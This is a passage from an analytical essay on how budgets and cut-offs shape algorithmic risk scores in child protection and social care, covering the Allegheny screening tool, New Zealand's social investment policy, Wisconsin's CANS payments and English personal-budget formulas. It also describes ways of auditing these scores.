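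The check leaves out most neglect, which seldom puts a child in hospital, and it doesn't test whether money affected the score. To test that, the county could compare models trained on data from years with plenty of foster places and years with few. If children with the same predicted risk of removal had more injuries when the training data came from a year with few places, the budget would have changed what the score meant.

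### Public cost as the target

Some models predict spending. The classic example of how this can go wrong comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that chose patients for a programme of extra help. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they had less access to care. The model predicted costs correctly and therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those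 who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Whereas the firm in that case used cost because it was convenient, New Zealand used it on purpose. *The "investment approach"* (James, 2015) describes how, from 2011, the Ministry of Social Development hired actuaries to estimate what each person on welfare benefits would cost the state over a lifetime. The ministry called this sum a liability and used it to decide who should get the most intensive help, starting with 16- and 17-year-olds and teenage single mothers.

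In 2015 the Modernising Child, Youth and Family Expert Panel proposed extending the approach to vulnerable children. It reported that young people on benefits who had been known to the child protection agency would cost the benefit system NZ$47,000 (40 per cent) more over their lives than other young claimants. Most of the savings from helping such children would go to the prison and benefit budgets, so the child protection agency had little financial reason to pay for that help.

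The best argument for the approach is that a lifetime estimate gives ministers a reason to spend early, whereas an annual budget rewards an agency for ignoring a child until the case becomes expensive. James quotes two of the ministry's managers, who argued that the surest way to reduce the liability was to improve people's lives, and that frontline staff cared a great deal about their clients and little about saving money. The estimates moved resources towards people with greater needs, such as single parents.

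In *The 'Investment Approach' is Not an Investment Approach*, Rosenberg (2015), an economist for the country's trade unions, replied that the ministry counted only costs to the government. The liability fell by the same amount whether someone left for a good job or became homeless, and in 2014 only 45.6 per cent of benefit cancellations were because the person had found work. Simon Chapple, a former chief economist at the ministry, noted that a benefit payment moves money from taxpayers to a claimant, so the country loses only the economic drag of the tax, usually estimated in New Zealand at 20 cents in the dollar. A full cost-benefit analysis would therefore value a dollar of benefit saved at 20 cents and a dollar of new earnings at a dollar. The liability measure counted the full dollar of benefit saved and ignored the new earnings.

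Judging cases by public cost alone can deny help to victims of abuse. Suppose a programme costs $30,000 a child. Without it, one child will probably spend time in care and prison, at a public cost of $300,000. The programme would cut that by a fifth, saving $60,000. Another child suffers years of emotional cruelty but later holds down a job, and costs the state $20,000 in all. Even if the programme prevented all of this child's suffering, it could save at most $20,000, less than it costs. An agency that considered only public cost would therefore help the first child but not the second.

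Death is an even harder case. Rosenberg cites a warning from New Zealand's Productivity Commission that early deaths from obesity would reduce the government's future liability. Children's early deaths would reduce it too. The expert panel reported that young people known to the child protection agency died between the ages of 10 and 22 at 1.7 to 2 times the rate of others, after allowing for some other risk factors. In *What is a good outcome?*, Keddell gives a different example and asks whether a service has failed if a disabled child and her parents need benefits all their lives.

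The consultants who designed the children's model for the panel saw these problems. They proposed putting money values on harms such as early death, building a separate index of well-being, and measuring need apart from the services a child received, so that unmet need would still be visible. The panel accepted that a liability measure was feasible, and agreed that non-financial measures should put it in context "where possible". Officials later went further, and Deutschle and Browne's *Lifetime Wellbeing Model for New Zealand Children* presents a version from the new children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki, under the phrase "Wellbeing, not liability". The Abuse in Care Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Economic Cost of Abuse in Care* also counts both the harm to survivors and the financial cost to the economy.

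People disagree about how much the liability idea changed practice. *Social investment is back* (Joy, 2024) argues that it became a major influence on Oranga Tamariki and led to more early removals of Māori babies. This is plausible, because removing a child in infancy is supposed to prevent decades of later costs, but the article makes no comparison that would separate the effect of the liability idea from that of other changes in those years.

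Labour-led governments renamed the policy "social wellbeing" after 2017, and the National Party promised in its 2023 election campaign to bring back social investment. A new Social Investment Agency opened in July 2024. According to RNZ's *Budget 2025* (2025), the government announced a NZ$190 million fund, part of a NZ$275 million commitment over four years. By January 2026 the agency's *Our Impact 2024-25* (2026) put total investment from the fund at more than NZ$290 million over four years.

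The revived version starts with groups. Willis, in *Social Investment Fund Open To Change Lives*, named the first three as children with a parent who is or has recently been in jail, children whose parents grew up in care, and children who were suspended or stood down from school before the age of 13. The minister cited both poor outcomes and cost as reasons for the choice, and has said that it also matters to measure outcomes other than money. One way to find out which reason matters more is to watch whether the fund ever chooses a group with terrible outcomes and low public costs. Critics can also use the fiscal argument. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Social investment* calculated that the first contracts came to NZ$2,000 to NZ$8,000 per person a year, called this woefully inadequate, and pointed out that a year in prison costs NZ$120,000.

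### Retraining on another target

Anyone who suspects that a target reflects the budget can ask the agency to measure how much the target changes which families are selected. The agency retrains the same kind of model on the same families with another target, then selects the same number of families from each ranking. The invented county with staff for 400 visits a week would take the top 400 of its 1,000 reports ranked by predicted removal, and the top 400 ranked by, say, predicted hospital injury. If 310 families are on both lists, changing the target replaces 90 families with 90 others. Because the number of visits stays the same, the swap comes from the model and its target, not from the size of the budget. The agency should then break down the two groups of 90 by age, allegation, race and district. Experienced workers can also read a sample of files from both groups without knowing which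 group each file came from.

Retraining a model will always move some families near the cut-off from one side to the other. The agency should therefore first retrain on the original target with a different random sample and count how many families swap. If 25 do, then 90 swapping after a change of target is evidence that the target matters, while 30 probably isn't.

The targets also need to come from different data sources. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes three outcomes in Allegheny's data that an auditor could compare: removal, whether the social worker upheld the allegations, and whether the county offered services. All three depend on the call having been screened in, so agreement between models trained on them would be little evidence about families whom nobody investigated. Hospital records cover those families as well as the investigated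 ones. To look for the budget's effect in particular, the agency can keep removal as the target and train one model on a normal year and another on a lean year. The teenagers in the earlier example would show up among the leavers.

Obermeyer and colleagues made this kind of comparison on their health data by training one model to predict total cost, one avoidable cost and one the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of that group in the total cost model and 26.7 per cent in the chronic conditions model. All three models predicted reasonably well, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

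The comparison should use the agency's actual number of places, because when places are scarce, small differences between groups' scores lead to large differences in their chances of selection. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) shows that when one group's average score is higher than another's, the ratio between their chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to *exp(t × ρ × Δ)*. Here *t* is the height of the cut-off, *ρ* is how precisely the score ranks people, and *Δ* is the gap between the averages. Suppose the gap is half a standard deviation and the ranking is exact. A cut-off that selects 16 per cent of the lower-scoring group selects 31 per cent of the higher-scoring group, about twice the share. A stricter cut-off that selects 0.6 per cent of the lower-scoring group selects 2.3 per cent of the higher-scoring group, nearly four times the share.

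If the gap reflects real need, a scarce service is going where it should. But if the gap comes from one district having fewer foster homes in the training years, the error grows when a smaller budget raises the cut-off or when the model becomes more precise. The evidence is weaker for precision than for scarcity, because the researchers varied precision by adding random noise to existing scores rather than comparing real models of different quality.

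The retraining gives the agency's board a list of the kinds of family that its choice of target affects, but it can't show which target is right. Outsiders can ask for the list as a table of counts that doesn't identify anyone.

### Tools that work from written instructions

A language model can rate a family without being trained on past removals or costs. Whoever sets it up writes the goal into its instructions, including what to look for, what counts as urgent, and perhaps what the service can afford. There may be no training label to audit, so the instructions need the same scrutiny.

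Moon and colleagues also tested such a tool. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, read 37,201 case notes on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and mark whether each note recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of notes that recorded none. Families served by inner-city teams averaged 0.443, compared with 0.385 for those in outer Toronto. As the researchers selected fewer families, the inner-city share grew relative to the outer Toronto share, though the estimates became erratic because so few families were left. The agency's funding can affect this score too. A mother on a waiting list for counselling may show no progress because the agency has too few counsellors, and her family's score would rise. A budget cut would then make families look riskier, which is the opposite of its effect on a score that predicts removals.

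Professionals and researchers had checked the model's marking on 6,031 of the notes. However, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help workers trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. A score built on a similar judgement may therefore be least reliable for the families who most need attention.

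An auditor can use a paired test to find out whether budget wording affects such a tool. The auditor runs several hundred case files, invented or with names removed, through the tool twice. The instructions are the same both times except for one sentence, such as "The placement budget is overspent this year." The facts about the child don't change, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from that sentence.

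Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the test needs a baseline. Suppose the auditor runs 500 files twice with identical instructions, and 20 get a lower urgency rating the second time while 18 get a higher one. With the budget sentence added, 62 get a lower rating and 17 a higher one. The sentence has lowered the ratings of a net 45 files, or 9 per cent, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. A third run with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, perhaps about an office move, would show whether any extra text has the same effect. The auditor should then read the files whose ratings changed, because the right response depends on whether they describe mild concerns or something as serious as babies with bruises.

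The test works only on the full instructions, including any that the supplier keeps hidden and any eligibility rules or price lists that the software inserts. If the instructions already contain budget wording, the auditor can remove it and see which ratings rise. A supplier that won't release the text can still run the test itself and hand over the results.

If the budget sentence makes the tool recommend a cheaper service but leaves the danger rating unchanged, a worker can see the mismatch and object. The trade-off is harder to notice if the sentence lowers the danger rating itself, because the child then appears safer to the worker.

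## Working out the price hidden in a cut-off

An agency can change who gets help by moving the cut-off, without changing its model or training target. Any cut-off implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with an unneeded intervention. Anyone who knows the risk at the cut-off can work out that judgement with one line of arithmetic, even if nobody at the agency ever made it.

### The rule

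Take a report about a child who has a chance *p* of needing protection. Call the cost of a missed case *M* and the cost of an unneeded investigation *U*, each measured against what would have followed from the right decision, so that a right decision costs nothing. Over many such reports, closing them costs *pM* on average and visiting them costs *(1 − p)U*. Visiting is worthwhile when

*pM > (1 − p)U*

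The two sides are equal at one value of *p*, which is where the cut-off *t* belongs:

*t = U / (U + M)*

Outsiders can often find out the cut-off but seldom the costs, so the formula is more useful to them turned round:

*M / U = (1 − t) / t*

This ratio is the implied price, the number of unneeded interventions that the cut-off treats as being as bad as one missed case.

| Risk at the cut-off | Implied price |
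|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

The price is partly moral and partly financial, because *U* and *M* both include money. Suppose that a visit to a child in danger prevents harm worth 98 units, that any visit uses staff time worth 10, and that a needless visit causes distress worth 12. Then *U* is 22 (the distress plus the wasted time), *M* is 88 (the harm less the staff time saved by staying away), and the cut-off should be 0.20. If the cost of a visit doubles, *U* rises to 32, *M* falls to 78 and the cut-off rises to 0.29. An agency can therefore have an honest reason to investigate less when visits cost more, but it should be able to say what it thinks the harm and the distress are worth.

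### What a staffing cut does to the price

An invented agency receives 10,000 reports a year and has the staff to investigate 4,000, starting with the highest predicted risk. It reaches its limit at a risk of 0.20, so this is its capacity cut-off, and the implied price is 4. The agency then loses a quarter of its investigators and can investigate only 3,000 reports, so the cut-off rises to 0.30 and the implied price falls to about 2.3. A manager made this change by adjusting a setting, without the board voting on whether missing a child should matter little more than half as much as it did last year.

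An agency that judges a cut by the price the cut produced will always approve of it. Here, the cut drops 1,000 reports with risks between 0.20 and 0.30. If their average risk is 0.25, about 250 of them would have had the predicted outcome, and investigating the other 750 would have been unnecessary. At the old price, 250 missed cases are as bad as 1,000 unneeded investigations, which is more than the 750 avoided, so the cut does more harm than good. At the new price, they are only as bad as 583, so the same cut looks like an improvement.

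The next year's figures also may not show 250 bad outcomes. If the model predicts removal from home after an investigation, as the AFST does, many of those children will stay at home because no investigator came. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that, while version 2 of the model was in use, fewer than 1 per cent of the general protective service referrals that staff screened out led to a removal within 180 days. That rate is low partly because screened-out families are at lower risk on average.

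Economists would describe the staffing cut with a shadow price, which is the value of relaxing a limit by one unit. Here the limit is the number of visits. If the board's view of *M* and *U* has not changed, one more visit at the cut-off is worth

*λ = tM − (1 − t)U*

If *U* is 1 and *M* is 4, the shadow price *λ* is zero at the old cut-off of 0.20, because the agency was already making every visit worth making. At 0.30 it is 0.5, so an extra visit would do half as much good as sparing a family a needless investigation, after accounting for the normal cost of the visit. If the board values sparing a family a needless investigation at $3,000, it should be willing to pay up to $1,500 above the normal cost for another visit.

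A cut-off of 0.30 could therefore mean that the agency now accepts a price of 2.3, or that it still believes the price is 4 but is short of staff. A critic can't tell which is true from the cut-off alone, but can from the agency's explanation. A director who tells the board that the price is still 4 and the shadow price is 0.5 is asking for more money, which the board may reasonably refuse because the money would do more good in family support. Telling the board instead that children below 0.30 are "low risk" hides the shortage.

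### Why ranked scores hide it

The calculation needs the risk at the cut-off, which a ranked score doesn't show. An AFST score of 20 means only that a child's predicted probability of removal would have been in the top 5 per cent of the developers' test records from 2010 to 2014. In a later year, more or fewer than 5 per cent of children may score 20.

The steps between scores are also uneven. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) point out in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* that two children who both score 19 can be further apart in risk than a child who scores 6 and another who scores 10. The researchers, who include developers of the tool, call the choice of 20 bands "not a principled decision". Nor does a score of 20 out of 20 mean that placement is nearly certain. For version 2, Allegheny County reported that around 55 per cent of the referrals where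 a child scored 20 ended in a placement within two years.

A ranked scale makes it natural to set the cut-off as a share of the caseload. The first AFST marked calls scoring 18 or more for mandatory investigation, which covered the riskiest 15 per cent. During the rebuild that began in 2017, the team decided to lower the cut-off to 16, which would have covered the riskiest 25 per cent, but version 2 launched with 18. It is easy to work out staff numbers from a share, but hard to work out a price unless someone publishes the outcomes.

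Chouldechova and colleagues reported that, at the 25 per cent cut-off, one of the better models flagged 58 per cent of the children who later entered care and 20 per cent of those who did not. About 13 per cent of investigated children entered care. Out of 1,000 investigated children, the model would flag roughly 75 of the 130 who entered care and 174 of the 870 who didn't, or 2.3 unneeded flags for each correct one. The implied price must be higher than 2.3, because it depends on the children just above the cut-off, who are at lower risk, while 2.3 is an average over everyone flagged, including the most obvious cases.

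Dividing an agency's total unneeded investigations by its total missed cases is even more misleading. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, counted both in Allegheny before and after the AFST. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county.) They counted a screened-out referral as missed if any child on it entered foster care within six months, and an investigation as unneeded if no child did. For every 1,000 referrals of White children, missed cases fell from 15.0 to 11.7 and unneeded investigations from 370 to 356. Both errors became rarer, yet the ratio rose from 25 to 30. Treating that ratio as the price would suggest that the county had started to give missed cases more weight, but better sorting could produce the same figures. The real price comes from the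 outcome rate for referrals that scored exactly 17 or 18, so that is the figure to request.

### The AFST's two default rules

The AFST has a cut-off near each end of its scale. The software defaults to investigation for scores at or above the upper cut-off, and to closing the referral for scores at or below the lower one. Staff can override either default, but when one applies, the screen shows a label such as "High-Risk Protocol" instead of the household's score, so the screener can't tell an 18 from a 20.

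| Introduced | Default is to investigate | Default is to close |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Score of 18 or more | No rule |
| November 2018 (version 2) | Score above 17, with a child under 16 (24% of referrals) | Score below 11, with every child at least 12 (4%) |
| October 2019 | Score above 17, with a child under 16 | Score of 12 or lower, with every child at least 7 |

The 2018 thresholds and shares come from Allegheny County's account of version 2, which gives the upper age limit as "16 years or younger" in one column and "Under Age 16" in the next. The date of the change to the lower rule comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues. The rules in the last row were still current in April 2024, according to a summary of research by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

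The county's test data give a rough range for the weight that version 2's cut-offs put on a missed case relative to an unneeded investigation. Among referrals that met the high-risk rule, 47.6 per cent had a child who entered care within two years, so investigating that whole group is worthwhile if a missed case is at least 1.1 times as bad as an unneeded investigation. (The county's text gives the rate as around 43 per cent, which would raise the threshold to 1.3.) Among referrals that met the low-risk rule, 7.6 per cent had a child who entered care within two years, so closing that whole group is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than about 12 times as bad. Somebody who thinks a missed case is as bad as 20 unneeded investigations should therefore object to the low-risk rule, while somebody who thinks it is as bad as five has no reason to object to either rule on these figures. The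 range is wide because it comes from group averages, and from referrals that staff had chosen to investigate.

Most of the choice concerns referrals that meet neither rule. The same data imply that this middle group included about 45 per cent of the referrals that ended in a placement, and that about 13 per cent of the group ended that way. The county has set no cut-off for these referrals, so the trade-off depends on what screeners do with the score they see.

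The upper rule defaults the highest-risk cases to investigation. This should add visits, because Allegheny County found that staff were screening out 27 per cent of such cases before the tool. Yet the *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) found no substantial rise in the number or proportion of children investigated under the first version. If visits rise at the top and the total stays level, they must fall lower down. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that investigations that did not lead to foster care became more common among high-scoring referrals and less common among the rest. With a fixed number of investigators, requiring more visits to one group means fewer visits to others, even if no rule mentions them. The age condition in version 2 frees a few of those visits by removing households in which every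 child is an older teenager from the default.

The first low-risk rule saved little. It covered about 400 of 10,000 referrals. Before the tool, staff had investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases. If that rate held for these 400, closing them all would save 192 visits. At a placement rate of 7.6 per cent, about 15 of those visits would have been to households where a child later entered care.

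The wider rule of October 2019 also covered households of children aged 12 and over with a top score of 11 or 12. The model ranks these households as riskier than those already covered, so each visit saved there probably means more missed cases. The rule also added households whose youngest child is between 7 and 11. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, somewhere between 40 and 55 per cent of referrals included no child under six, so the new age limit, unlike the old one, leaves a large part of the caseload eligible if the scores are low enough.

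An age condition works like a higher price for younger children. The 2018 rule closed a low-scoring report about a 12-year-old by default, but let the screener decide on a report about an 8-year-old with the same score. That extra caution makes sense if younger children are less able to protect themselves or tell anyone what is happening. The 2019 change removed it for children aged 7 to 11. Whether that was right depends largely on how many referrals the change moved into default closure and how many of those children later came to harm. The county could work out both from its own records.

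### Scoring a household by its highest-scoring child

In 2023 the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights questions, published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit that examined the county's choice to show screeners only a household's highest score, or a label based on it. The audit gives the example of an invented family whose children are 5, 10 and 15 and score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the 5-year-old, but the whole household gets the high-risk label because of the 15-year-old's score.

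The county gave the auditors de-identified records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, close to the data used to build version 2. It also supplied the weights of several versions of the model and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors mostly studied a slightly updated version 2. They re-scored the test records under different policies and compared the results. These policies included showing each child's own score, only the alleged victim's score, the household's highest score or the protocol label. They also retrained the model without certain kinds of data.

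With individual scores, Black and other families were spread similarly over most of the scale. Under the household rule the county used, 33 per cent of Black households would have been labelled high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. A household counts as Black if the records describe anyone on the referral as Black. Family size doesn't explain the gap, since Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. But the gap widened with size. On referrals naming five or more people, the high-risk rule would have recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others.

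Using the highest score among a household's children lowers the effective cut-off for large families. If 15 per cent of children score 18 or more and siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with one child would have a 15 per cent chance of reaching the cut-off, and a household with three would have a 39 per cent chance. Siblings' scores resemble each other, so the true effect is smaller, but it still shows in the county's figures: 15 per cent of children reach the cut-off, compared with 24 per cent of referrals.

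The county has a reasonable case for using the highest score of any child on a referral. Its staff must assess every child on the referral, a policy older than the tool, and one visit can protect them all. The chance that at least one child in a household will enter care is also at least as high as the chance for the child at most risk, and usually higher. Showing only the alleged victim's score would ignore the danger to the other children, and the county's documents describe the choice of which child gets that label as "somewhat arbitrary". But if the county wants to act on household risk, the developers could train a model to predict whether any child in the household will enter care. The county could then state its cut-off as a household risk, and the formula would apply directly. The published accuracy figures are mostly for individual children, even though the county applies its rule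 to households. The ACLU found that the tool often looked best when measured the county's way, and sometimes looked less accurate and more racially uneven when measured as staff use it.

A gap of 33 to 20 doesn't show by itself that the cut-off is unfair, because the two groups may differ in need, or in how readily the county has removed their children. It also doesn't show that the tool made things worse, because the audit compared different ways of using the AFST and didn't compare them with what screeners did before it. Rittenhouse and colleagues made the comparison with earlier practice and found that the racial gap in investigation rates shrank after the launch, by 3.3 percentage points from 10.9.

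The retraining results are harder to answer because they show that two models can be almost equally accurate, share a cut-off and still send investigators to different families. The implied price does not reveal this choice between models. Retraining without juvenile probation records lowered the model's chance of ranking a child who entered care above one who did not, but only from 73.9 to 73.7 per cent. It reduced the share of families with such a record who were labelled high risk by over 10 per cent. Such records appear in 27 per cent of referrals of Black households and 9 per cent of other referrals.

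### How far to trust the price

The formula treats the predicted risk as the true one. A calibration check tests this by asking whether, for example, about 30 per cent of the children given a 30 per cent risk have the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a close copy of the first AFST and found that, at a score of 20, 50 per cent of Black children and 30 per cent of White children entered care. A cut-off around that score would imply a price of about 1 for Black children and 2.3 for White children, even though both groups appear to face the same rule. Allegheny County noted a slight difference in the same direction in version 2. Using observed rates near the cut-off instead of predicted ones, separately for each group, corrects the formula.

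Even a well-calibrated model predicts only its target, so a price based on removal is a price per missed removal, and removal is an imperfect sign of danger. At a removal risk of 0.30, the price is 2.3 unneeded visits. If a third of the children who stay home also needed help, then 53 per cent of the children at the cut-off needed a visit, and the price falls to about 0.9. If instead every child who stayed home was fine and a third of the removals were unjustified, then 20 per cent needed a visit, and the price rises to 4. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the unneeded share after the launch also depended on the definition. Investigations in which no child entered foster care made up between 36 and 41 per cent of all referrals, while those that found no substantiated allegation made up between 18 and 20 per cent. An implied price should always come with the definitions of "missed" and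 "unneeded" behind it.

The simple rule also assumes that a visit does equal good for every child in danger. Suppose a teenager has a risk of 0.40 and a visit would prevent a quarter of the harm, while a toddler has a risk of 0.25 and a visit would prevent four-fifths. With a cut-off of 0.30, the investigator visits only the teenager. But if a missed case is four times as bad as an unneeded visit, only the visit to the toddler is worth making. If visits prevent a share *b* of the harm, the implied price becomes *(1 − t) / (bt)*. For example, when visits prevent half the harm, a cut-off of 0.30 implies a price of 4.7.

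*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) provides some direct evidence about what visits do at the AFST's upper cut-off. It compared children just above the line, who are investigated by default, with children just below it. Those above had fewer injuries and more preventative health care over the next two months, with similar effects across sex, race and age. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. The benefit seems to come from the investigation and not from removal, so some visits evidently helped even though a count based on removals would class them as unneeded. That weakens the case for raising the upper cut-off. The results are little help in setting the lower cut-off, where the children are older and at less risk, and a visit may achieve less.

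The price is what somebody would have to believe for the cut-off to be in the right place, even if nobody at the agency believes it. Officials will usually be right if they object that nobody there ever thought a missed child was worth 2.3 needless visits. They chose a round number, or the top quarter of cases, or whatever the staff could manage. Even Rittenhouse and colleagues, who are better placed than most to know, write that "we do not know the costs and benefits of investigation". But if nobody at the agency is prepared to defend the price, the cut-off needs another justification, such as a shortage of staff that the agency states openly.

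These objections make a single figure such as 2.3 unreliable, so an auditor should give a range. Comparisons between cut-offs are more reliable. If the invented agency's model overstates every risk by a factor of two, the true cut-offs are 0.10 and 0.15, and the price falls from 9 to 5.7 instead of from 4 to 2.3. Both prices are much higher, but the percentage fall is nearly as large. Raising the cut-off lowers the price under any of these definitions, as long as higher scores go with greater need and visits do about as much good at one cut-off as at the other.

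The list of people affected doesn't depend on the formula. When an agency moves its cut-off, it can count the reports that score between the old and new cut-offs and examine them the same way it would examine the families swapped when the training target changes. Workers who haven't seen the scores can then say how many of those families they would visit if they had the staff.

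## Checking whether one score sets both care and payment

A cut-off changes the decision at only one score, but when a funder pays by needs score, every step up the scale changes somebody's income or hours of care. The people filling in the assessment usually know this. A higher score means more income for a foster parent or more help at home for an older person, while a lower score helps a manager with an overspent budget. Once people start moving the score for these reasons, it no longer describes need, and a later reader can't tell how far it has moved.

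### The "rate-setting tool"

The fullest account of one score setting both care and payment comes from Wisconsin, where caseworkers assess foster children's mental health using Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). A caseworker rates the child on 104 items in eight areas. The designers meant the ratings to help the people around a child discuss her needs and plan her care. The state then added an algorithm that uses the same ratings to choose her mental health services, pick one of five levels of foster home and set the foster parents' pay. Caseworkers complete CANS within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months.

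For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at an agency that serves about 900 families and 1,300 children, watching 55 meetings and interviewing 20 staff. Seventeen of the 20 knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool", and 18 acknowledged that caseworkers manipulated scores to raise payments. If foster parents objected to the resulting rate, the caseworker entered higher needs until the rate was acceptable. One supervisor said that "children are being exploited for payment".

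A follow-up paper, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), gives three reasons for raising scores. First, good foster homes are scarce, and staff will do almost anything to stop a placement breaking down, because repeated moves harm children. Second, the basic rate is low, and some foster parents had given notice because they couldn't afford to keep a child. The third reason is greed. A supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next, whatever that child needed. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise a payment without attracting attention. Eight of the 20 interviewees did not consider the resulting decisions unethical or unsound.

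The six-monthly review makes the problem worse by cutting the pay of foster parents who succeed. If they take a child to therapy and she becomes calmer, her recorded needs fall and so does their income. One supervisor said some of the most committed foster parents got half as much as others who made no effort.

Caseworkers had an honest alternative. They could ask a supervisor to approve an exceptional rate. But the request took extra time, and the agency judged caseworkers partly on submitting CANS promptly. A supervisor said people rarely thought of the exceptional rate until the day before the deadline. Auditors of similar systems should count these requests. If an agency has hardly any, yet foster parents often dispute their pay, staff are probably settling the disputes through the scores.

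Staff raised some scores because money for foster parents was short, but they also lowered scores when they couldn't find suitable places. The algorithm might recommend a residential centre for a child with severe needs, but most centres had few openings. Saxena and Guha report that staff then lowered the score to allow a group home or foster home that was poorly equipped for the child. A moderate score might therefore describe a child with moderate needs or a child with severe needs for whom no residential place could be found.

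Some altered scores were arguably closer to the truth. One child became severely depressed every year around the winter holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. The raised scores predicted the child's needs better than accurate ones would have, but somebody reading them in November would think the child was already severely depressed.

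### What raised scores do to care and to later models

The algorithm also uses the scores to recommend services, so a child whose foster parents need more money may be sent to therapy for a problem they don't have. Twelve of the 20 staff recognised this. A case manager described a therapist asking such a child why he was so sad, and the child replying that he wasn't. The sessions cost money, take up a therapist's time and teach a child that something is wrong with him. The agency used changes in the scores to judge whether children were improving. If foster parents keep reporting the old behaviour to protect their income, an effective treatment will appear not to have worked.

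A model trained on these scores would reproduce the distortion. Suppose 100 foster children have high needs, and 40 of their placements break down within a year. Caseworkers also record high needs for another 100 children, whose needs are really moderate, so that their foster parents can afford to continue. Only 10 of those placements break down. The records now show 50 breakdowns among 200 high-needs children, so a model would estimate the risk at 25 per cent. The risk for the children who really have high needs is 40 per cent, so an agency relying on the model might give their foster parents too little support. If the agency also used the records to plan services, it would buy twice as many places in intensive therapy as it needed.

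It is not known how common this distortion is. Saxena and colleagues interviewed only staff and did not compare scores with payments or case files, so they could not say how many scores had been raised or by how much. The follow-up covers 80 meetings over two years, but it appears to draw on the same 20 interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation. Only two of those 20 people were case managers, the staff who fill in the assessment. Still, 18 of the 20 described the practice even though it reflects badly on their own agency, so it probably exists there. Agencies that use CANS without linking it to pay may not have this problem.

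The same agency had a second assessment, called 7ei, that tracked how children and carers were coping with trauma and did not set anyone's pay. The agency's leaders refused to reduce it to a single score because they expected people to manipulate the score. Staff liked 7ei much better. However, the agency had also invested in training, expert supervision and team meetings to support 7ei, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from keeping the assessment separate from pay.

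### From points to pounds in English social care

English councils put a price on adults' needs too. Under the Care Act 2014, a care plan must include a personal budget, the amount the council will spend on meeting the person's needs. The person can take it as cash, leave the council to arrange the care, or combine the two. Many councils begin with an estimate called an indicative budget, which they calculate with a resource allocation system.

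Public Law Project's *Community Care Law* (2011), a set of workshop notes by the solicitor Simon Garlick, describes how councils usually turn a person's needs into a budget. The person answers a questionnaire, with help if necessary, choosing between levels of need in areas such as personal care and managing risk. The council gives points for each answer, deducts some if relatives already provide the care, and leaves out needs it has no duty to meet. It then converts the total into money, often using a table of point bands, where 46 to 49 points give one sum and 50 to 54 the next. The person plans their support around that figure. The council is then supposed to check that the plan will meet the person's needs, and to raise the budget if it won't.

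To price a point, the council takes a sample of people who already receive care. If their care costs *B* in total, they score *A* points between them, and the council holds back a share *h* for contingencies, the value of a point is

*v = (1 − h) × B / A*

Suppose 100 people score a total of 3,000 points and their care costs £1.5 million a year. Each point would be worth £500, but the standard model holds back about 20 per cent, which lowers it to £400. Somebody with 30 points then gets an indicative budget of £12,000, although care for people with that score costs £15,000 on average. The council intends to spend the money held back on people whose indicative budgets turn out to be too small. If staff don't make those adjustments, the council saves a fifth of the cost without changing anybody's recorded needs. Garlick suspected that councils' savings depended on staff not making them.

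Some councils scaled the figures down more directly. Series (2012), in *Relaaaaaaax, just have (blind) faith in your RAS*, describes "deflators", which cut every indicative budget by a set proportion, usually between 5 and 20 per cent. Hackney's software included a deflator, though the council said it had chosen not to use it.

Under a fixed budget, exaggeration also takes money from people who answer honestly. Suppose half the people in a council's area inflate their points by 20 per cent. Total points rise by 10 per cent, so when the council next reprices a point to fit the same budget, its value falls by about 9 per cent. The people who exaggerated are then about 9 per cent better off, and those who answered honestly are about 9 per cent worse off.

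Councils were aware of this temptation. Croydon, in south London, refused to give Series its formula because people might provide "inappropriate answers" to get more money. It also insisted that the tool did not "allocate" anything, and Series replied that it couldn't argue both. Cornwall had refused an earlier request on similar grounds, according to Community Care, a trade magazine. A note added to The Small Places' *Hi Ho, Hi Ho, off to the ICO we go* (2012) records that Croydon later released the formula. Secrecy makes it harder for applicants to aim at a particular sum, but it does little to stop staff, who see hundreds of results and can work out which answers raise the payment. It also prevents outsiders from discovering a deflator.

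### What the council records showed

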